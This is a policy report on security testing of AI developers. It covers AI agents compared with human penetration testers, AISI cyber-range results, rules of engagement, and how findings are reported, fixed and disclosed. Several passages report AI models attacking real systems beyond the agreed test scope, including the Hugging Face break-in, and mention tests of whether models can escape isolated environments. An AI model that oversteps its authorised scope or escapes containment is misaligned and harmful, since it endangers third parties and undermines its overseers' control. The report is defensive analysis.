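In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a large university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. All of them started with a student's account. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours, and counted only what their own agent system, ARTEMIS, found in its first ten hours.

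ARTEMIS divides the work among several agents and checks their findings before submitting them. Lin and colleagues ran it once with OpenAI's GPT-5 and once with a mix of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Cost per hour | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 100% | About $60 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 9 | 82% | $59 | 2 |
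| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | $18 | 7 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 6.9 | 97% | About $60 | – |

The ranking takes into account how serious and technically difficult the findings were. The better version of ARTEMIS would have come third by number of valid findings alone. At these hourly rates, a valid finding cost about $87 from the average professional, $66 from the better version and $30 from the cheaper one. These figures leave out the time spent checking reports, and five of the cheaper version's 11 reports were false.

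People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that both versions of ARTEMIS missed because they couldn't use a graphical interface. Both versions got into an old server that the professionals had given up on. A developer that replaced its human testers with agents like these would save money but lose some coverage.

The software around a model also affects the result. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but only two of them when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An AI agent may therefore fail to break into a developer's network because it was poorly set up. OpenAI similarly warns, in its advice on outside evaluations, that a standard set-up can understate what a model can do.

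Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show whether the agents would have gone undetected.

### Results from 2026

The models in that study are now well out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude often placed in the top 25% in hacking competitions designed for humans, but lagged behind the best teams. Since then, AISI has had to keep building harder simulated networks because models have beaten the earlier ones.

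One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model did better and also completed a second network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest network so far.

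| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately build in a way to break into it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

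Twelve successes in 12 attempts show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network. A human red team exercise gives a much less precise result, because a single success is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. But the 78% applies only to Zero Energy, where a set-up error gave the model a head start, the model's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching. An attentive security team could lower the success rate considerably. When CISA attacked a water utility, the staff took affected machines off the network within 20 minutes.

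### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the two abilities separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

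Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations with early access were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on using those models.

In the time-to-compromise model by McQueen and colleagues, if AI reduced the time an expert needs to make an attack tool from 5.8 days to one, the average time to break into their system with 19 known flaws would fall from 2.9 days to one. For a system with no known flaws, it would fall only from 21 days to about 16, because the expert would still have to wait for a new flaw. These unvalidated figures suggest that better exploitation mainly threatens companies that are slow to repair known flaws, while better discovery also threatens companies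 that repair them promptly.

AI models seem to have become better at finding flaws since Epoch AI's review. In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

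Models have also used these abilities outside test environments. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, models it was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### How quickly a test result goes out of date

AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

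A European bank can go three years between red team exercises. In that time, the length of the tasks would grow about 23-fold at the slower rate and about 200-fold at the faster one. A single exercise that took the full 62 weeks or so allowed by EU rules would span three doublings at the faster rate. AISI cautions that its trend is not a forecast. The trend also comes from tests without defenders, and longer tasks don't translate directly into fewer person-weeks for an attacker.

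Still, a new AI tool can weaken an earlier test result. In the earlier example, six testers failed to break in over seven weeks, which put the average effort for a break-in at 14 person-weeks or more, or at least $112,000 of labour. If a new tool lets the same people do the same work in a fifth of the time, that lower bound falls to about 3 person-weeks and $22,400.

A successful test doesn't go out of date in this way until the developer closes the route the testers used. Some defences also stay effective longer than others. If a hardware limit makes copying the weights take 185 days, a better hacking tool doesn't shorten that time unless it can defeat the limit.

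How soon a test result goes out of date depends on which models attackers can get, especially ones they can download and run without the maker's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A developer that tests itself with the best closed model can therefore see what someone with a downloadable model might manage about half a year later. AISI doesn't know whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' performance as quickly.

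A developer should therefore test on a regular schedule and also when AI tools change. A new model with capabilities the last one lacked is a good reason to repeat a test that the defences previously withstood. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

### Defenders can test more often too

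The same tools make testing much cheaper. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which staff used AI models to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform that had the same defences but no real data. The attacking agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data. It succeeded by combining five steps that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to uncover. One model found this route for less than £150, and computing for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

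This is one of the closest published equivalents to a test of an AI developer, because a researcher's account is also a likely starting point for an attack on model weights. Having models review the platform's source code was the easiest method to start, and it produced the most reports of serious flaws. It also took the most staff time, because many of the reports turned out to be minor or unusable and the most experienced engineers had to sort through them.

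The exercise also tested the defenders' tools. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it. AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models change.

AI developers have begun to test their own systems in a similar way. Anthropic says that since it developed Mythos Preview, it has used its models to look for weaknesses in its isolated computing environments, and that it also tests whether unreleased models can escape from them. OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test its research systems regularly, and is working towards continuous red teaming by AI agents. Neither company has published how often these attempts succeed.

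Frequent automated tests also let a developer separate changes in the tools from changes in the defences. The developer could run last year's model and this year's against its current network. If last year's model used to get in and now fails, the defences have probably improved. If this year's model gets in and last year's doesn't, the developer has learned what the new tools add. Each model would need several runs, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

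### Rules for AI testers

AI testers need rules of engagement as much as human ones do. In mid-2026, models attacked real systems or people during several outside evaluations that the organisers had meant to limit to simulated ones. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It now requires a reason for allowing such access and is introducing live monitoring of test runs.

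In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its outside evaluations, covering how it agrees their scope, when testers may use the internet and when they must stop. Anthropic asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt
- allow no internet access by default, and check this before each evaluation
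- look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand
- confirm that the task is possible
- monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope

These changes make tests safer but can also make a target look harder to attack than it is. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A model that cannot download tools or look anything up may fail where a criminal using the same model would succeed.

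### Does attack or defence gain more?

Defenders have several advantages. They can give an AI agent their source code, network plans and employee accounts, while an attacker has to steal these or do without, and the defenders' agent doesn't need to hide. A leading AI developer can also test itself with a model that nobody outside the company has yet.

There is some evidence that repeated testing leaves fewer easy flaws to find. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had reportedly run several AI tools on its code before they tried Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. An AI developer's network is less likely to run short of easy flaws, because it is much larger than one program and its staff keep adding new systems.

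AI has clearly made flaws easier to find, but it is much less clear that it has made them easier to fix. This helps attackers, who don't have to fix anything. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Its changes included reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Few companies could repeat an effort on this scale every time a better model appears.

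A leading developer probably gains more from AI tools than most criminals do if it repairs flaws within weeks of its models finding them, because the criminals may have to wait months for a comparable model without safeguards. The developer doesn't have this head start over a state that already has such a model. Its advantage is also smaller at its suppliers, since it can't test or repair their systems without their cooperation.

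### Do staff and budget still describe an attacker?

RAND's attacker classes are based largely on people, time and money, and AI agents weaken the link between them. If an outside group in the OC3 class spent its whole $1 million budget on agents at the cheaper ARTEMIS version's price, it could buy almost 55,000 hours of work, or about 1,370 forty-hour weeks. That is more than ten times the 130 person-weeks its own members can supply, and about a quarter of the work an OC4 group of 100 people can do in a year.

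More testing time doesn't necessarily add skill, since a thousand copies of a mediocre agent may all miss the same flaw. But newer models also supply skill. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model to look for serious flaws overnight and have a working attack by morning.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Real attackers may already be using AI without such direction. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cyber services and benefits from concern about such attacks.

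Some of RAND's 2024 estimates therefore need more revision than others. RAND's experts gave amateurs (OC1) at most a 20% chance of finding and using an unknown flaw. This looks too low for an amateur who has a model like GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards. The estimates for bribing an employee, getting an agent hired or seizing a building by force need much less revision, because these attacks still depend on people, money and a willingness to break the law.

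The classes remain useful for those threats, but for attacks through software, a developer also has to specify which AI model it assumes the attacker has. At $50 per attempt, a single OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for 200 attempts on a network like Zero Energy.

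## How should findings be recorded and acted on?

A test helps a developer only if readers of the report can judge how hard the attack was and someone then fixes the weaknesses the testers found. The European rules for banks cover both in detail.

### What a test report has to contain

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) tells testers to list the goals they reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, any help they got from the control team, and every response by the defenders that they know of. Failed routes belong in the report because they are the evidence of which defences held.

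The ECB also wants the testers' opinion on what they could have done with a real attacker's time and resources, and on how skilled an attacker would need to be to do what they did. In the ECB's example, the testers imitate a state, but an intermediate hacker with existing tools could have done the same. A developer that gets this result has learned about its security against ordinary criminals, even if the exercise was called a test against a state.

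The ECB's list of required contents doesn't include the testers' working time. It should, because the European Union rules allow a red team of three or more people, with no upper limit. The report should also list the AI tools the testers used.

Here is a summary of an invented exercise at an AI developer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker imitated | A criminal group in RAND's OC3 class that wants to sell the weights |
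| Target | A 2-terabyte stand-in for the newest model's weights, in long-term storage |
| Excluded by the rules | Break-ins at buildings, bribery, the cloud company's systems, the servers that run the model for customers |
| Starting access | None; a researcher's account from week 5, because the testers had failed to get one |
| Effort | 5 testers × 12 weeks, plus 8 person-weeks of preparation = 68 person-weeks |
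| AI tools | The best publicly available model, with its normal safeguards |
| Goals | Get an account: no. Reach the stand-in: yes, in week 9. Copy all of it out of the company: no, only 6% |
| Skill needed | Published tools and ordinary experience, for the step from the account to the stand-in |
| Detection | An automatic alarm in week 6, which staff closed as false; staff cut the connection in week 11, two days after copying began |
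| Seen but not exploited | A backup server with an outdated login system |
| In scope but not tried | An attack through a software supplier |

Readers need the whole table to see that the company's outer defences held for four weeks, that its inner ones were weak, and that a limit on outgoing data probably stopped the testers from stealing the model. Without the table, the developer could truthfully announce only that experts had tried for twelve weeks to steal its model and failed, while a critic could truthfully say only that testers had reached the weights by week 9.

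Readers can work out from the table how strong that limit is. The testers copied 120 gigabytes in two days. At that rate, the whole file would have taken about 33 days, so the defenders stopped them about a month before they would have finished. But the backup server may hold another copy of the weights and have no such limit. If the report left out that server because the testers never broke into it, readers would be too confident that the weights are safe.

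### Following one finding to closure

The most serious finding in the invented exercise is that any researcher's account can open the store that holds the weights. A score based only on the technical flaw might be moderate, because an attacker needs a login first. The ECB advises testers to also consider where the flaw is, how close it is to a critical system and what an attacker could do next. Here, an attacker who took over any researcher's account could reach the weights, so the flaw is urgent.

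The backup server should also be rated. Gekker and colleagues want testing specifications to cover weaknesses that testers notice but can't exploit during the exercise. The sensible default is to treat such a weakness as real until someone has tested it properly, especially if the testers ran out of time.

Each finding needs an owner. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) requires firms to name who is responsible for each repair and to put one person at management level in charge of the whole plan. The owner must have enough authority to make the change. An engineer who runs the storage system can't take access away from hundreds of researchers if the head of research objects.

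Gekker and colleagues give example deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones, and leave enforcement to company policy or regulators. Under the European timetable, a repair plan may not be due until 18 weeks after the attack ends, plus the time the authority takes to check the reports. In the invented exercise, the testers reached the stand-in three weeks before the end, so the developer could know about the flaw for 21 weeks before it had to produce a plan. The two-week deadline for urgent flaws should therefore start on the day the testers report the flaw to the control team. If the repair would cut the exercise short, the control team can close the route and let the testers continue from the position they had reached.

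A bank may put off fixing a flaw if it is willing to take the risk or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but the ECB requires it to justify the decision. Accepting the risk is reasonable for minor flaws, but it is also an easy way to avoid dealing with an awkward finding. In CISA's November 2024 exercise, the testers got in through outdated software after managers had accepted the risk of using it. At an AI developer, much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company, so the manager whose project the repair would delay shouldn't be the only one to approve leaving a flaw unfixed. The approval should also have an expiry date, because better AI tools may soon make the flaw easier to exploit.

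### Retests and design faults

Once a fix is installed, somebody has to try the attack again. The Bank of England advises firms to check that the fix works in practice and has reduced their exposure. It also suggests deciding early how to judge whether a finding is closed.

One failed retest may not be enough to show that a repair worked. If a route worked about half the time before the repair, a single retest would fail half the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes five failures in a row to bring the chance that an ineffective repair passes below 5% (0.5⁵ ≈ 3%). For a route that worked every time, one failed retest is enough to show that the exact route is closed, though the testers should also try close variants. The original testers can retest fastest because they know the route, but a new team is more likely to find a way around the repair.

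Several findings may have the same cause. The ECB gives the example of computers that lack the latest security updates. The firm has to update those computers and improve the process that let them fall behind. In its guidance, the ECB tells testers to write separate recommendations for the flaws and their causes. The Bank of England likewise warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place.

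Gekker and colleagues want specifications to define when findings call for a change in a system's architecture, but they don't propose a rule. A developer could send a problem to whoever is in charge of the system's design if:

- two or more findings have the same cause
- a flaw comes back after its repair
- testers get around a repair within days

In the invented exercise, the testers might find that researchers' accounts can also open the training data and the backups. Three separate repairs would fix the existing systems, but the next system the company builds would have the same flaw, because accounts get wide access by default.

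Nobody can redesign a company's access system in two weeks, so a strict two-week deadline may push staff towards a patch instead. The finding therefore needs two deadlines. Within two weeks, the developer removes the most dangerous access or moves the weights elsewhere. The redesign has a later deadline and its own retest, and the finding stays open until that retest is done.

### The closing steps in Europe

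According to the ECB (2025), a test under its framework ends with a fixed series of steps, which the binding European Union rules also require. Each step can go wrong in a way an attentive reader can spot.

| Step | Deadline | How it can fail | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' report | 4 weeks after the attack ends | Testers describe only what worked | No failed routes or missed goals |
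| Defenders' report | 10 weeks after the attack ends | Staff find traces in the logs afterwards and count them as detections | No alerts or incident tickets dated during the attack |
| Joint replay and purple teaming | Also within 10 weeks | Testers give a presentation and defenders listen | Nobody corrects the timeline or raises an untried route |
| Summary and repair plan | 8 weeks after the authority has checked both reports | Staff plan patches and ignore the causes | Similar findings with separate owners; dates that keep moving |
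| Attestation | After the authority approves the summary and plan | Readers mistake it for a pass | The company cites it without saying which goals the testers reached |

The defenders get the attackers' report before they finish their own, so they may remember noticing more than they did. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks them to support their timeline with evidence such as incident tickets and the times when staff opened them. It also suggests that they search all their logs for attack steps that left a trace but weren't detected. The search is useful because the remedy depends on what it finds. If the logs contain no trace of a step, the company has to record more, and if they contain a trace that set off no alarm, somebody has to write a better detection rule. In the invented exercise, staff dismissed an alarm, so new software probably wouldn't have helped.

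Defenders may also reject the testers' findings, as long as they give reasons and discuss them at the replay. They sometimes know things the testers don't, for example that a repair is already under way.

The law requires the attestation to include the dates, the functions covered, any that were in scope but not tested, the outside service providers that took part, whether the firm used its own staff as testers, and how many days the attack lasted. It does not have to include whether the testers reached any of their goals. When one European authority accepts a test that another supervised, the ECB expects the firm to share the summary and the repair plan along with the attestation. If regulators need all three documents, customers of an AI developer should also ask for more than the attestation.

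### Repairs that nobody tracked

Security flaws can go unfixed when nobody is in charge of following up, as happened at the US Defense Department. In 2012, its inspector general found that military organisations weren't effectively fixing or tracking the flaws that the department's red teams had discovered. The organisations agreed to do better, but the inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that they still weren't fixing or tracking flaws consistently.

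The auditors gave several reasons. Organisations hadn't worked out what the flaws meant for their missions, set aside resources for repairs, or passed the red teams' reports to everyone who needed to act. No office in the department was responsible for making sure repairs happened. US Southern Command sent the auditors evidence of repair work on 19 of 41 flaws, or 46%. It may have fixed some of the others, but auditors can't count repairs that weren't documented.

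In June 2026, more than six years later, Oversight.gov, a US government website, still listed four recommendations from the DoD OIG (2020) audit as open. One told Southern Command to rank its remaining flaws by risk and fix the worst immediately. A recommendation can stay open because paperwork is missing, even if the flaw has been fixed. Even so, a department with ten accredited red teams clearly found it easier to discover weaknesses than to get them fixed.

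An AI developer is much smaller and can avoid most of this by keeping a single list of findings, each with an owner and a date, and sending it to the chief executive every month. The most useful figure on the list is the age of the oldest urgent finding, because it falls only when someone deals with the hardest findings. A company can raise its percentage of closed findings by fixing just the easy ones.

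### Who should see the results

| Reader | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Goals reached, likely harm, overdue repairs, decisions that need its approval | Technical steps |
| Regulator | The full report, at least to read on site | A copy of its own |
| Other developers | Causes, types of attack that worked, repairs that held | The company's name and network details |
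| Public | Scope, effort, goals reached, time to detection, results of retests | Anything that would help someone repeat the attack |

The ECB wants the attackers' report to open with a short, non-technical summary for senior managers and the board. At a minimum, a regulator that supervises the test has the right to visit the firm and read the whole report there. This limits the number of copies without letting the firm hide a bad result.

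Inside the company, very few people should receive the full report, because some of the attackers a developer worries about are its own employees. Anthropic lets all full-time employees read the full version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which works for a list of goals but would be a mistake for a report on unfixed flaws. The ECB tells testers to use a code name throughout the report, leave out the firm's name and keep a register of every copy. A developer should also store the report away from the network it describes, in case a real intruder is still there.

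### Secrecy against disclosure

The case for secrecy is that a detailed report would help attackers. It would still help them after the flaws were fixed, because it also describes how the network is built, what the defenders watch and which routes aren't worth trying. Publishing only the overall result can help them too. A criminal group that read that testers needed 25 person-weeks to get from an account to the weights would know it had the resources to try. A developer that has to publish everything may also ask its testers to be less thorough.

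However, outsiders can't check a claim of strong security if they never see any test results. Customers can't compare developers, and a company that spends heavily on security gets no more credit than one that only describes its plans.

Most of this conflict goes away if the developer publishes the result separately from the method, and only after the repairs have passed a retest. The figure of 25 person-weeks is much less useful to criminals once the route is closed. But a redesign can take a year, and a company could postpone publication forever by leaving one finding open, so there also has to be a deadline. Six months after the attack would be reasonable for a summary that leaves out any unrepaired findings and discloses the omission.

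Before 2023, regulators shared the general findings from CBEST tests only with the firms that took part, according to the law firm Linklaters (2023), but they now publish them. These summaries are too general to help an attacker much, so they don't show that it would be safe to publish results for a named company.

### Redaction, shared lessons and independent summaries

Redaction is the simplest compromise, but the Pentagon audit shows how it can go wrong. The public summary says that organisations had fixed some flaws, partly fixed others and left the rest, but the numbers are redacted. Readers can't tell whether a tenth of the flaws remained or most of them. Department-wide totals would have helped an attacker very little. A developer redacting its own report also has an obvious interest in removing embarrassing details along with dangerous ones.

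A better approach is to write a separate summary for readers who weren't involved in the test, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes. The summary leaves out technical detail but must include the scope and the reasons for it, the goals reached and missed, any help the testers received, and what the defenders noticed. It should also mention controls that the testers couldn't get past. An AI developer could publish a similar summary, though the attack routes and methods that the ECB's version also covers are better kept for regulators.

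Banerjee and Aarne propose sharing anonymised lessons from classified tests. They also propose a centre, run by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings and incident reports. They point out that competition law may not protect companies that share information about attacks such as training data poisoning, and want the government to explicitly protect them.

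Such a centre would help developers repair flaws that others have found, but it would not help the public. It would also give its members little anonymity. Banerjee and Aarne name five developers as members, so each could rule itself out as the source of a lesson and be left with four candidates. A detail about the cloud provider might narrow those to one.

The remaining option is a summary by an independent assessor who has read everything. Gekker and colleagues suggest security-cleared assessors, different levels of disclosure for different readers, and strict rules for handling data. They argue that a company's wish to protect its trade secrets shouldn't limit what assessors may examine, especially for high-risk systems.

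This is the best of the compromises if the assessor fills in a fixed form. A company can negotiate the wording of free text, but readers will notice if the line for "goals reached" is blank. The form could follow the table for the invented exercise, leaving out the technical details and adding how many urgent findings had passed a retest. How well this works still depends on who picks and pays the assessor.

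A developer can also disclose delays without helping attackers. Anthropic's roadmap has a public log of changes to its goals. In May 2026, the company moved a deadline for its trial of extreme security rules from 15 May to 30 September, saying it wanted the staff for broader security improvements. A similar log could show how many urgent repairs were overdue.

### Decisions to train, deploy or delay

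Before a developer decides whether to delay anything because of a flaw found in testing, it has to search its logs for signs that someone else has already used the flaw. Postponing a release won't recover weights that an intruder has already copied.

What a developer should delay depends on where the flaw is. If testers can reach the weights in research storage, delaying the model's release does little, because the weights are already exposed. The developer should instead put off training a more capable model, or train it on systems that the flaw doesn't affect. A flaw in the servers that customers use is a reason to delay deployment, or to deploy from fewer data centres. If testers could have changed the training data or code, the developer has to check both before the next training run. It also has to examine any model it trained while the flaw was open.

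A test result alone can't settle whether to delay. Suppose a four-week delay costs $3 million a day, or $84 million in total, and a theft would do $10 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 0.84 percentage points. If the company counts only its own losses, say $2 billion, the delay must lower the chance by more than 4.2 points. No affordable series of tests can measure the chance of theft that precisely, so managers have to use judgement. Outsiders may want a say in the decision because a company that ignores harm to others will delay too rarely.

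Writing down the consequences before the test helps, because after a bad result, with a launch date approaching, it is much easier to find reasons why the test was unrealistic. For example, a developer might decide that if a team with an OC3 group's resources reaches the stand-in without the defenders responding, it will not put a more capable model on those systems until the repair passes a retest.

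If testers fail to reach the model, that removes one reason to delay, but it doesn't show that going ahead is safe. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", so a past result shouldn't count as permission to train a future model.

### Optimising for the test

When a release depends on a test, the developer has a strong reason to make the test easy. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may come to treat security assessments as a formality and improve their scores without improving their defences. A developer can choose lenient testers, exclude its weakest systems or schedule the test just after a clean-up. It can also downgrade a finding from urgent to medium to avoid the two-week deadline. An outsider who sees only the final report will miss the downgrade, but an assessor can check for it by comparing the testers'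 original ratings with those in the repair plan.

A developer can also run several tests and publish only the most favorable result. Suppose testers have a 50% chance of getting in. If the developer commissions four independent tests, there is a 94% chance that at least one team will fail (1 − 0.5⁴), giving the developer a result it can publish. To prevent this, the developer should register the scope and goals of each test with an outside body before the test starts, and report on every registered test.

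The ECB's tests have no pass mark, so banks have less reason to hold their testers back. The ECB calls the tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments" and wants authorities to treat the follow-up as a learning experience. But the European system works partly because a supervisor reads the repair plan and can ask about it afterwards. An AI developer with neither a pass mark nor a supervisor could learn a great deal from a test without acting on the results.

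A better condition for training or release is that the developer has fixed every urgent finding and the fixes have passed a retest. Developers then aren't penalized for hiring testers who find many flaws, only for leaving those flaws unfixed. A developer would still benefit from hiring testers who find nothing, so someone else should approve the team and the scope, as the test manager does for a bank. Gekker and colleagues would also let the government make spot checks, which are harder to prepare for than scheduled tests.
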